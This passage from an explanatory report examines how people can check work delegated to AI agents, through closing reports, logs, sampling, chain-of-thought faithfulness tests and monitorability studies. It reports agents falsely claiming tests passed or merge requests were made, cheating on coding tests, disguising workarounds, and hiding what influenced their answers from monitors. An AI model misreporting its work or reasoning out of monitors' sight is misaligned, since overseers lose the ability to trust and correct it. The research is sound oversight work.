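These figures mostly reflect how short the reports are. If each claim can match only one action, a report with four claims can cover at most 4 ÷ 59 = 6.8 percent of a 59-action session. A reader who inferred four actions from it, all correctly, would score only 0.13. Readers don't want a report as long as the log, and "I read the configuration files" may be a good description of ten actions. Reports were also about equally incomplete whether or not the developer later changed the agent's code (the difference was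 1.6 percentage points), so an incomplete report does little to predict such changes.

The content of the claims is more worrying. About a third of them described outcomes, such as a fixed bug, rather than actions. In one session, the agent reported that all tests passed, but the log showed it had only searched the test files and never run them. In another, it reported creating a request to merge its code, but the log contained no such step.

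It is harder to say how common such claims are. When a person checked 99 of the claims that the simple rules could not classify, they found support in the logs for 36, while the model doing the same job accepted about two thirds. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore drew no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35 percent of all claims lacked support. They think the true figure is higher because the model accepted too many claims.

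Agents also dropped an average of 27.7 percent of their planned steps. This is often sensible, since an agent learns as it works, and developers were no more likely to change the code afterwards when the agent had departed further from its plan. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log, with a correlation of 0.55.

Part of that correlation follows from how the measure is defined. If every planned step appears in the log in the planned order, anything the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so the report can't be closer to the plan than to the log. The definition doesn't explain why, in the sessions that strayed furthest from the plan, reports resembled the plan more than the log. One possible reason is that the researchers classified plans and reports by their wording but log entries by the tool used, which could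 make plans and reports look more alike than they were.

If the drift is real, closing reports are least reliable when the agent departed from its plan. For example, an agent that planned to check the zoo's admission rules but didn't might write a report that implies it did.

### How long the full record takes to read

A reviewer who doubts the closing report can check the longer records, if the product provides them. Lotz and Wenzel (2026) argue in *Research with AI Agents* that researchers should read critically everything an agent produces but hardly have time to, and that recorded reasoning is usually too long for a person to review.

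*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, 100,000 words take about seven hours. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so they would need about five and a half to nine and a half hours.

Those rates are for ordinary reading. Brysbaert mentions an older estimate of 138 words a minute for reading to memorize. At that speed, 100,000 words would take 12 hours, but Brysbaert doubts that people switch between fixed speeds for different purposes. Reviewing a technical log is probably slower than reading an article, because the reviewer has to judge each step as well as understand it.

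A token is about three quarters of an English word on average. OpenAI says that its models may produce from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for a response, and advises developers who are starting out to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. An agent calls the model many times in one task, so its record can be much longer. The third row below assumes, for illustration, that each of the 59 actions in a typical coding session comes with 1,000 tokens of reasoning and results.

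| Text | Tokens | Words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief reasoning before one answer | 500 | 375 | Under 2 minutes |
| One response that fills the suggested space | 25,000 | 18,750 | 79 minutes |
| A session of 59 actions | 59,000 | 44,250 | 3 hours |
| A very long agent run | 1,000,000 | 750,000 | 53 hours |

The tasks that people can delegate are also getting bigger. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures this with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do a task that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's mostly software tasks, time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply them by about ten in a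 year.

A 27-hour horizon means that a person can hand over a task that would take more than three days' work, with about an even chance of getting it back done correctly. The 27 hours are the time the task would take by hand, not the time the agent works or the time its record takes to read. If the reviewer spends 40 minutes on the record, as in the earlier worked example, that is 2.5 percent of the 27 hours and enough time to read about 9,500 words.

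Most people would want much better than even odds before they stopped checking. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that accurately measuring a time horizon at 99 percent reliability would require many more tasks, all of them very short. It also mentions follow-up work in which agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. So some work that passes automatic checks has faults that show up only on closer review.

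It's hard to know how quickly the records will grow. If they grew in proportion to the time horizon, they would be ten times as long in a year, and reviewers would read no faster. But better models may take fewer wrong turns and need fewer steps. The time horizon is also an uneven scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

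### Reading a sample

A reviewer without time to read the whole record can read a random sample of its steps. If one step is bad and the reviewer reads 10 percent of the steps, the chance that the sample includes the bad one is 10 percent. If five steps are bad, the chance of missing all of them is about 0.9⁵ = 0.59, so the chance of including at least one is about 41 percent. For a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the five, the reviewer would have to read about 45 percent of the steps.

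The reviewer also has to recognize a bad step on meeting it. The two right-hand columns below assume that this happens half the time.

| Share of steps read | Meets the only bad step | Meets at least one of five | Recognizes the only bad step | Recognizes at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 5% | 23% |
| 25% | 25% | 76% | 13% | 49% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 25% | 76% |

The last column is probably too optimistic, because it treats the five steps as independent chances to catch a mistake. Bad steps in one task often share a cause, and when they do, a reviewer who misses the first is likely to miss the others. For example, a parent who had forgotten that toddlers get in free would accept "four people" in every step where it appeared.

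Sampling also can't find a step that the agent left out, such as opening the zoo's page of admission rules.

For some purposes, reviewers can do better by choosing which steps to read. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, 1,148 actions, or 0.3 percent, matched a pattern for commands that are difficult or impossible to undo, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. There was about one for every five sessions, few enough for a person to read them all. Reading such commands is a good way to check an agent's conduct, but it does little to help reviewers find a wrong assumption, which can be in any step.

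Random sampling is more useful for judging an agent over many tasks. Suppose a manager picks 20 finished tasks at random, reviews each one thoroughly and finds no errors. The manager can then be 95 percent confident that the agent makes errors in fewer than about 14 percent of such tasks, provided the reviews would have caught any errors. That may be enough to decide whether to keep delegating this kind of work, but an error in the next task is still quite possible.

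### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

Specialists with far better access than an ordinary user have the same problem. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside investigators studied a July 2026 security incident involving OpenAI's agents. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts that included raw chains of thought. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI let them publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of that reasoning.

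Most of the 1,300 transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even if they averaged only one million tokens, which is probably too low, the set would contain about 975 million words. One person reading for 2,000 hours a year would need 34 years to finish it. Three people reading eight hours a day for six days would get through about 2.1 million words, or fewer than three transcripts.

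The investigators therefore left most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. By the final visit, OpenAI was letting them process up to 400 million tokens a minute, roughly what 1.3 million people could read in that time. They used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

The agents then produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. At 500 words a page, a thousand pages would take 35 hours to read, so the investigators could not fully review the analysis either. They tried to check parts of it by hand, but excerpts of reasoning were hard to interpret without a lot of the surrounding text. If that is generally true, checking a random 10 percent of an agent's steps takes much more than 10 percent of the time needed to read the whole record.

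Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early version of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, so their summaries may have been too charitable. METR thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. The investigators had to defer to the agents "to a substantial extent".

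## Whether the written reasoning shows how the answer was reached

METR's investigators could read raw chains of thought, but even a reviewer with the full text and time to read it would have to decide whether it described what led to the answer.

### Faithful, correct and plausible

Faithfulness is how closely the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. It is easy to confuse with correctness (whether the answer is right) and plausibility (whether the reasoning convinces a reader). In the zoo task, where day tickets are $20 cheaper than the pass, a response can lack any one of these and still have the other two.

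| What the agent did | Correct? | Plausible? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted four paying visitors, wrote that down and recommended the pass | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copied "buy day tickets" from a parents' forum, then wrote out a sum with the same result | Yes | Yes | No |
| Let the toddler in free, but wrote only "three paying visitors" | Yes | No, to a parent who thinks it forgot a child | Yes |

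The unfaithful sum doesn't harm the parent, because anyone can check a sum without knowing where it came from. Faithfulness matters more when the reader has to trust the stated reasons. Suppose the agent comparing holiday destinations gives a city a low safety score and cites its crime figures, but the score came from an old email in which the user complained about a noisy night there. The figures may be accurate, but a user who knew about the email would probably ignore the score.

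Researchers test the faithfulness of written reasoning by changing something and observing what happens to the answer and the text. They do this because they can't yet find the cause of an answer by looking directly inside the model.

### Planting a hint

In the most common test, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and records the answer, then asks it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is D. If the model switches to D, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

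*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 would mention the influence of a biased prompt when explaining their answers to 13 kinds of reasoning problem. Some prompts suggested a wrong answer, and others contained worked examples in which the answer was always A. Accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

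Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt asked for it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 mentioned it 39 percent of the time.

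At those rates, a reader learns little about whether the model used a hint when the text doesn't mention one. Suppose a model uses a hint half the time, mentions it in 25 percent of those cases, and never mentions it otherwise. If the text doesn't mention the hint, the chance that the model used it falls only from 50 percent to 0.375 ÷ 0.875 ≈ 43 percent.

An agent may also find hints in the documents it opens. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models with publicly downloadable weights on 5,000 prompts that revealed a user's preference. One scenario concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees and included signs that the user was liberal or conservative. The preference appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. It was either summarized plainly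 or left for the model to infer from raw material such as emails. A separate model judged whether the chain of thought stated an intention to tailor the answer to the preference.

All 15 models stated that intention less often when the preference came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, and less often when they had to infer it. The difference between the tool and the user's message ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap for only seven of them, and in some of those cases it did so by making their reasoning less open about preferences in the user's message.

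This test is stricter than the older ones because a passing mention of the preference doesn't count. But each question has two sides, so some answers will match the planted preference by chance, and in those cases there is no influence to disclose. If preferences from tools influenced the models less, a larger share of the matches would be due to chance, which could explain part of the gap. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only questions on which the model took no firm side without the hint. Even if the true gap is smaller, it is a problem for delegation, because agents get much of their information as raw documents returned by tools.

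### Cutting the reasoning short

Researchers can also test whether the text affects the answer. One method is to cut a chain of thought off after the first sentence and make the model answer immediately, then do the same after two sentences, and so on. If the answer is the same at every point, the later sentences probably didn't influence it. Another method is to insert an error and let the model continue. In the zoo example, a researcher could change "three paying visitors" to "four". If the agent still recommended day tickets, the sum didn't determine its recommendation.

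Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran both tests on an Anthropic model in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Writing out the reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10 percent of the time on three of eight sets of questions, but more than 60 percent of the time on algebra word problems. On most of the tasks, larger models' answers depended less on the written reasoning.

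Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, used a finer version of the test. They fed a model more and more of its own reasoning and looked for passages that clearly changed the probability of its final answer by more than ten percentage points. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b judged who was in the wrong in everyday disputes, 15 percent of its chains of thought contained such a passage. When the larger gpt-oss-120b answered hard science questions, 42 percent did. As in 2023, the text mattered more where there was something to work out, though here the models differed as well as the tasks.

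These tests can make reasoning look less faithful than it is. If an agent checks a sum by doing it twice, removing the second calculation doesn't change the answer, even though the agent really did both. Similarly, if twenty passages each contribute a little, none would exceed the ten-point threshold. The tests can also miss omissions, since a model can follow its written steps and still respond to a hint they don't mention.

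### When a model has to write to think

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from most of the leading AI companies and several institutes, is the best-known defense of reading models' written reasoning despite its imperfections. Its argument starts from the transformer, the design nearly all of these models use, which passes information up through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. To bring a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom for further work, the model has to write it down. A long enough series of steps that each depend on the last must therefore pass through the text, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers.

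A reader has two reasons to expect the written reasoning to be useful. On hard tasks, the model needs to write out its reasoning. On easier ones, it may do so out of habit, which is less dependable because training can change habits. People can usually understand the text because models learn to write from human language. Korbak and colleagues conclude that the text can be worth monitoring even if it is an incomplete account of how the model reached its answer.

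METR tested this idea in August 2025, in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. It replaced the simple hints of earlier studies with hints that took work to decode, and the models almost always showed that work in their text. This suggests that the earlier results were so poor because those studies used the kind of hint that is easiest to leave out. Copying the letter D from a professor's remark, for example, takes no intermediate steps.

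*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that harder tasks consistently had lower monitorability, the degree to which a reader of the available evidence can tell what a system is doing. This is compatible with the argument from necessity, because the influence on an answer can be simple even when the question is hard. A model can copy a hint as easily on a difficult physics problem as on an easy one, and the reasoning around the hint may be longer. The argument implies only that some of the reasoning will be in the text, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the part a reader needs may be missing. They also expect the argument to cover fewer tasks as models become able to do more without writing.

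The argument mainly concerned automated systems that look for dangerous behavior, which often takes planning. A person reviewing delegated work usually has a more ordinary question, such as why the agent preferred one option to another. If the answer depends on a long calculation, such as a tax return in which each figure feeds into the next, the argument helps, because the model probably had to write down many of the steps.

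But an agent can often make the decisive choice in a delegated task without writing out any steps. Assuming that a two-year-old needs a ticket is a single step, and so is leaning towards the option the user seems to favor. The agent in the coin-flip trial could have found respectable reasons for either option. So written reasoning is probably a better guide to how a long calculation went than to why an agent chose one option in a close decision, and a reviewer could often check the calculation without the written reasoning.

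### OpenAI's three kinds of test

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, proposes measuring monitorability directly, without first settling whether the written reasoning is faithful. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of an agent's actions, such as whether a hint influenced an answer. The monitor is a second model that reads the evidence.

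*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference with an example. A model doing a long multiplication may use the fact that 2 × 2 = 4 without writing it down. Its text is then not completely faithful, but any reader who knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow it. Text can be unhelpful because the information is missing or because the reader can't understand it, and the measure counts both.

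Intervention tests extend the hint test. Researchers run a task with and without a change, such as adding a patient's own opinion to medical notes, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer. They tell the monitor that the change was present in both cases, so it has to find signs of influence in what the model wrote.

Process tests use problems that can be solved in only a few known ways, which human experts list in advance. In one problem, the model must find the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, that travels 1,000 meters before it decays. The experts found three ways to solve it, all using ideas from special relativity. The answers to such problems are hard to guess, so a model that gets one right has almost certainly used one of the listed ways, and the monitor looks for signs of it.

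In outcome-property tests, the researchers can tell what the model did without reading its reasoning. For example, if code passes the tests for an impossible task, the model must have cheated. The monitor has to find evidence of the cheating.

OpenAI scores a monitor by g-mean², which is its true positive rate (the share of real cases it flags) multiplied by its true negative rate (the share of other cases it leaves unflagged). If a hint influenced 100 of 200 answers, and the monitor flags 80 of those and leaves 90 of the other 100 unflagged, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flagged everything would score 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flagged half the answers at random would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

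The score doesn't depend on how common the behavior is, so it is useful for comparing models that misbehave at different rates. For the same reason, a reviewer can't use it to judge how far to trust a flag. The table shows the monitor with a score of 0.72 applied to 1,000 runs.

| Runs with the behavior | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
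| 50 of 1,000 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 10 of 1,000 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

Hint tests need a further adjustment because nobody can be sure which answers the hint caused. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that guesses among four options, so it picks the hinted one 25 percent of the time without the hint. With the hint, it picks that option 85 percent of the time. The hint must have caused at least (0.85 − 0.25) ÷ 0.85 = 71 percent of those choices, and a monitor that flags 71 percent of them gets the full score for true positive rate. But in the example, the model follows the hint 80 percent of the time and guesses otherwise, so the hint actually caused 0.80 ÷ 0.85 = 94 percent of them. A monitor could therefore get the full score while missing about a quarter of the answers the hint influenced.

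With small samples, a hint that has no effect can also appear to have one by chance. In April 2026, OpenAI released most of the test data along with a correction for this, which uses 60 percent of the samples to decide whether a hint had an effect and the rest to compute the score. With the correction, one apparent decline in monitorability during training turned out to be mostly noise.

### What the monitors could tell

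OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that in almost all of its 13 evaluations, monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only the actions and final answers. This is good evidence that the reasoning is informative, whether or not it is faithful. But scores were very low on a test of whether the reasoning reveals that a model is siding with the user. A user who wants an agent's independent opinion would particularly want to know when this is happening.

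The monitor in all these tests was a model, usually GPT-5 Thinking at a high reasoning setting, with access to raw chains of thought. Guan and colleagues point out that a monitor that couldn't read French couldn't monitor reasoning written in French, even if that reasoning were faithful. By the same logic, a high score for GPT-5 Thinking doesn't show that a parent with ten minutes and a reasoning summary could reach the same conclusions. Longer chains of thought were generally easier for models to monitor, but they take a person longer to read.

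Asking the agent follow-up questions also helps a monitoring model more than it would help most users. OpenAI asked models questions such as whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way. Monitors improved more when they could read the new reasoning the question prompted than when they saw only the reply, which is all that users get from products that hide the reasoning.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra writes less. In a few tests, though, Astra's was less monitorable even when the two models' chains of thought were equally long. In one of these tests, the patient's opinion shifted Astra's diagnoses, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent medical rationale.

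The patient's opinion in this test is always the right diagnosis, so following it makes the answers more accurate. The written reasoning can therefore be plausible and lead to a correct diagnosis without showing where the diagnosis came from. A doctor might then treat the patient's view and the agent's reasoning as independent evidence, when the reasoning was partly based on that view. Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so in this test the doctor might learn more about the opinion's influence from the answer than from the reasoning.

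Astra's wording can also make its reasoning harder to interpret. On impossible coding tasks, it often described a workaround as ordinary code restructuring, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described bypassing the restriction. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose findings appear in the card, could generally follow Astra's raw reasoning but found it more compressed than that of earlier models, with more unclear phrases. It also found that up to 80 percent of the reasoning summaries were missing on some long tasks.

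### Training models to write more informative reasoning

*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* warns that penalizing reasoning developers dislike can make the written reasoning less informative without changing the behavior behind it.

Anwar and colleagues propose rewarding reasoning for how much it reveals about the answer, without judging its content. The model makes several attempts at the same prompt, each with its own reasoning and answer. For each attempt, the method divides the probability of the answer given that attempt's reasoning by the answer's average probability given the reasoning from all the attempts. The reward is the logarithm of this ratio, adjusted for the answer's length.

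Suppose one attempt at the zoo task ends in "day tickets" and another in "buy the pass". If "day tickets" has a probability of 90 percent given the first attempt's reasoning and 10 percent given the second's, the average is 50 percent and the reward is ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.59. If the reasoning is so vague that the probability is 50 percent in both cases, the reward is ln(1) = 0. Over many prompts, the model learns to write reasoning from which its answer can be predicted.

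The training focuses on the less informative attempts, so that a model can't do well by improving text that was already clear. It also penalizes the model if the same reasoning starts leading to different answers, because otherwise the model could earn the reward by giving ordinary words private meanings.

All the experiments used open-weight models. Some started with models whose reasoning had become less informative because of earlier training, and others started with ordinary models. The table gives three of the results.

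| Model and task | What the monitor had to do | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, coding | Catch programs that cheat on their tests | 1.4% caught | 37.4% caught |
| gpt-oss-120b, customer support | Catch false denials of a product defect | 39.5% caught | 93.1% caught |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, harmful requests | Predict whether the response will be safe | 63.8% balanced accuracy | 74.6% balanced accuracy |

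Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, rose by about five points on two other sets of harmful requests. In the coding experiment, simply rewarding longer reasoning produced texts of similar length, but the monitor caught only 3.9 percent of the cheating, so length explains little of the gain.

The coding monitor also raised few false alarms after training, at 3.9 percent. Its g-mean², the true positive rate times the true negative rate, rose from about 0.01 to 0.374 × 0.961 ≈ 0.36. That is a large improvement but not far above the 0.25 a coin toss would score, and the monitor still missed more than 60 percent of the programs that cheated.

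Some of the benefit came from changes in behavior. Cheating in the coding task fell from 86 to 27 percent of attempts, and genuinely correct programs rose from 11 to 49 percent. Anwar and colleagues found both "revelation", in which a model does the same thing but writes about it more openly, and "replacement", in which it does something else. Replacement helps the user, but it doesn't make the reasoning behind the old behavior easier to read.

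There was also some evidence that the reasoning became more faithful after training. Before training, the coding model often described a general solution and then wrote a program that just contained the answers to the visible tests. Afterwards, its descriptions matched its programs more often. But on harmful requests, the written reasoning had no more influence on the outcome than before. On the everyday disputes, the share of chains of thought with a passage that clearly changed the answer rose from 15 to 18 percent, which is well within the margin of error.

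The method can also undo some of the damage from training a model to write briefly, which developers do to save money. Training for brevity had lowered gpt-oss-120b's score on science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4, as judged by another model. The method recovered 56 percent of that loss, or about 0.18 of a point, and kept 80 percent of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24 percent of the loss.

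*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tried three other training methods, including one that rewards a model according to how well a monitor can read it. Scores generally improved, but how much depended on the method, the model and the monitor. The study's two ways of scoring sometimes led to different conclusions about the same task.

It isn't yet clear whether such gains would persist after further training. Anwar and colleagues also leave multi-step agents to future research, because sampling and scoring alternative continuations takes a lot of compute when each attempt is a long series of actions.

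## Reasoning that is never written down

The argument that a model must write to think applies only to problems too long for it to solve without writing. An agent that has read the zoo's ticket prices can now recommend the pass without writing down any steps. If it assumed that the two-year-old pays, that assumption won't be written down either.

### How a model solves a problem without writing

A transformer's layers pass long lists of numbers, called activations, from one layer to the next. Each layer changes these numbers using the model's weights, which are set during training. The number of layers, called the model's depth, limits how many steps the model can take in sequence before it has to write something.

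In the zoo task, the agent's original calculation was 2 × $30 = $60 for the adults and 2 × $20 = $40 for the children, then $60 + $40 = $100 a visit, 3 × $100 = $300 for the year, and $300 − $260 = $40 saved. The first two products don't depend on each other, so a model can work them out at the same time. The calculation therefore takes four steps in order: multiply, add, multiply and subtract. A model with enough layers for those four steps can begin its answer with "$40". Real models don't assign exactly one step to each layer, but their layers still limit how many steps they can do in order without writing any down.

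A model can do more reasoning steps in a row if it writes its reasoning down. Suppose it has 100 layers and each layer can do one step. One pass through the layers then allows at most 100 steps in a row. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, each feeding into the next, the limit rises to 100 × 1,000 = 100,000. A complicated tax return may need that many steps, but comparing two ticket prices doesn't.

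Researchers usually call unwritten reasoning "no-CoT" reasoning, after the abbreviation for chain of thought. Even a developer with the raw chain of thought can't read it, so it is hidden whether or not the company that sells the model decides to hide anything.

### Why better base models need to write less

Developers call the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, pretraining. The result is a base model, and its perplexity measures how well it predicts. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the n tokens that actually came next, its perplexity is

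(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

For two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been chosen from four equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better predictions.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer draganover (2026), collects evidence that the lower a base model's perplexity, the more the finished model can do without writing out its reasoning. A likely reason is that people often write down a result and leave out the working. If a web page lists some prices and then a total, a model can predict the total well only by adding up the prices before it produces the next token. Better models also recognize more kinds of problem and can skip steps that a weaker model would need to work through, much as most adults know that 12 × 12 is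 144 without multiplying.

The evidence is a correlation, and base models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and newer, so perplexity may be a proxy for several causes. Still, developers are all trying to lower it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how OpenAI has proposed perplexity as a shared measure for comparing the capability of different companies' models and has published its own measurements. If draganover is right, a company that lowers its models' perplexity should also expect them to need less written reasoning.

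### What OpenAI varied and measured

On November 10, 2026, OpenAI published its own study of the causes. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Jeffrey Wang, Jakub Pachocki and colleagues (2026) examined four parts of how developers build a model. They measured two proxies, which are stand-ins for something harder to measure. No-CoT capability is how well a model solves problems without written working, and CoT controllability is how well it can follow instructions about what its written reasoning contains.

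| Part of development | What it involves | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Learning to predict text | Lower perplexity improves unwritten reasoning |
| Architecture | How the layers are arranged and used | Some changes improve unwritten reasoning |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewarding the model for successful attempts at tasks | Can increase control over written reasoning |
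| Model-generated data | Training on text that models wrote | Can increase control over written reasoning |

The finding on reinforcement learning differs from what OpenAI reported in March 2026, which was that models had little control over their written reasoning and that more reinforcement learning reduced that control. The two results may both be right, since OpenAI's models and training methods changed considerably in between. But the March result was one of the more reassuring ones, and it no longer seems safe to rely on.

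Wang and colleagues call the proxies imperfect, and neither measures what a model writes during ordinary work. A model may write out steps even when it could solve the problem without them, and it may never receive instructions about its reasoning even if it could follow them. The researchers still conclude that as models become more intelligent, they will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

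Of the two, unwritten reasoning probably matters more to someone reviewing delegated work, because every user gives an agent problems it might solve without writing down its reasoning, while few users tell an agent what to leave out of its reasoning.

### Forty minutes of mathematics

The UK's AI Security Institute measures unwritten reasoning when it tests new models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

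The institute gave models mathematics problems to solve without written working and estimated how long each problem would take a strong competition student. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes, according to a Chinese news account of the report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

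The exact figure for Astra is uncertain. The institute estimated about 30 minutes when it evaluated the model for OpenAI's system card in September. It had little time for that evaluation, and it warned that contamination might have made the estimate too high. The model may have seen some of the test problems during training, in which case it could recall the answers instead of working them out.

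Even 30 minutes would be well above the earlier trend. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) applied METR's time horizon measure to models that write no reasoning, and found that this horizon had doubled roughly every year. At that rate, going from 6 minutes to 40 would take almost three years. The two groups used different tests, so the comparison is only approximate.

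Agents should still produce plenty of text on long tasks. The 27-hour software tasks that public models can complete about half the time are about 40 times as long as the mathematics problems Astra solves without writing. According to 凤凰网, the institute thinks monitoring remains useful, especially for behavior that takes long reasoning, though it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. Google DeepMind has acknowledged a similar decline in its Gemini 4 Argon model, so the problem isn't confined to OpenAI.

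But a 27-hour task contains hundreds of short decisions, such as which page to trust or whether the user would mind a layover. Few of them would take a strong student 40 minutes, so an agent can now make almost any one of them without writing down its reasoning, even if the whole task takes a million tokens.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, two days before OpenAI released Astra, the news site The Information reported that the model used a technique called "recurrent depth". Its source was an unnamed person with knowledge of Astra's development.

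A model with recurrent depth runs the same layers more than once before it produces a token. If a 60-layer model runs its middle 20 layers twice, it performs 80 layers of computation in sequence without being any larger. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that this makes the technique commercially attractive, because a smaller, cheaper model can do more. The model can also do more computation before it has to write anything down.

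Some researchers feared that this was a step towards "neuralese", meaning reasoning that a model does in its internal numbers instead of in words. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the news, if true, might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". But recurrent depth is a much smaller change than neuralese. As long as the number of repeats is small and fixed, the model can still do only a limited amount of reasoning per token and has to write to reason further.

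Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. In the same statement, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 translated in *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026), he said that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and was getting worse for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture. He also said he wanted to prevent confused media reports from setting off a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

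According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI disputes The Information's report and says that Astra writes out less of its reasoning, but that the company didn't intend this. But Hashim points out that Pachocki didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence. The two sides mainly disagree about how much the recurrence matters.

OpenAI's system card for Astra, published with the model, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor. The company writes that if monitorability falls by similar amounts in later models, it would probably soon have "significantly reduced confidence" in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehavior with its current monitors. It is looking for ways to reverse the trend but isn't sure they will work.

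Hashim takes Pachocki's number as a sign that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning, since GPT-4 couldn't do much in one step. This is reasonable for long problems, but depth limits only the number of consecutive steps, and a better-trained model can do more with each one. The institute's results suggest that Astra does. If it has at most twice GPT-4's depth and can still solve far harder problems without writing than any model the institute had tested before, then depth alone is a poor guide to how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down.

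The same evidence makes it hard to say what caused the change. OpenAI found in its November study that both lower perplexity and some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning, so recurrent depth and ordinary progress in pretraining are both plausible contributors. Draganover thinks that repeating layers can add to the effect of lower perplexity. People outside OpenAI can't separate the two effects without knowing more about how Astra works.

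Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, has proposed that companies report the "opaque serial depth" of their most capable models, which is roughly how long a chain of computation can get before it has to pass through readable text. Outside evaluators would verify the reports. They wouldn't need to see the models' designs, because interviews with employees and a channel for whistleblowers could be enough.

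Some of Astra's critics object to any use of the technique, however small its effect so far. They think no company should give up readable reasoning for better performance, because competitors will then feel free to do the same. Pachocki has some sympathy with the underlying concern. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Pachocki was one of the researchers who wrote with Korbak and Balesni in 2025 asking developers to evaluate and report how monitorable their models are. OpenAI did report this for Astra, which is why the decline in monitorability is public.

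### What a short explanation can tell a reviewer

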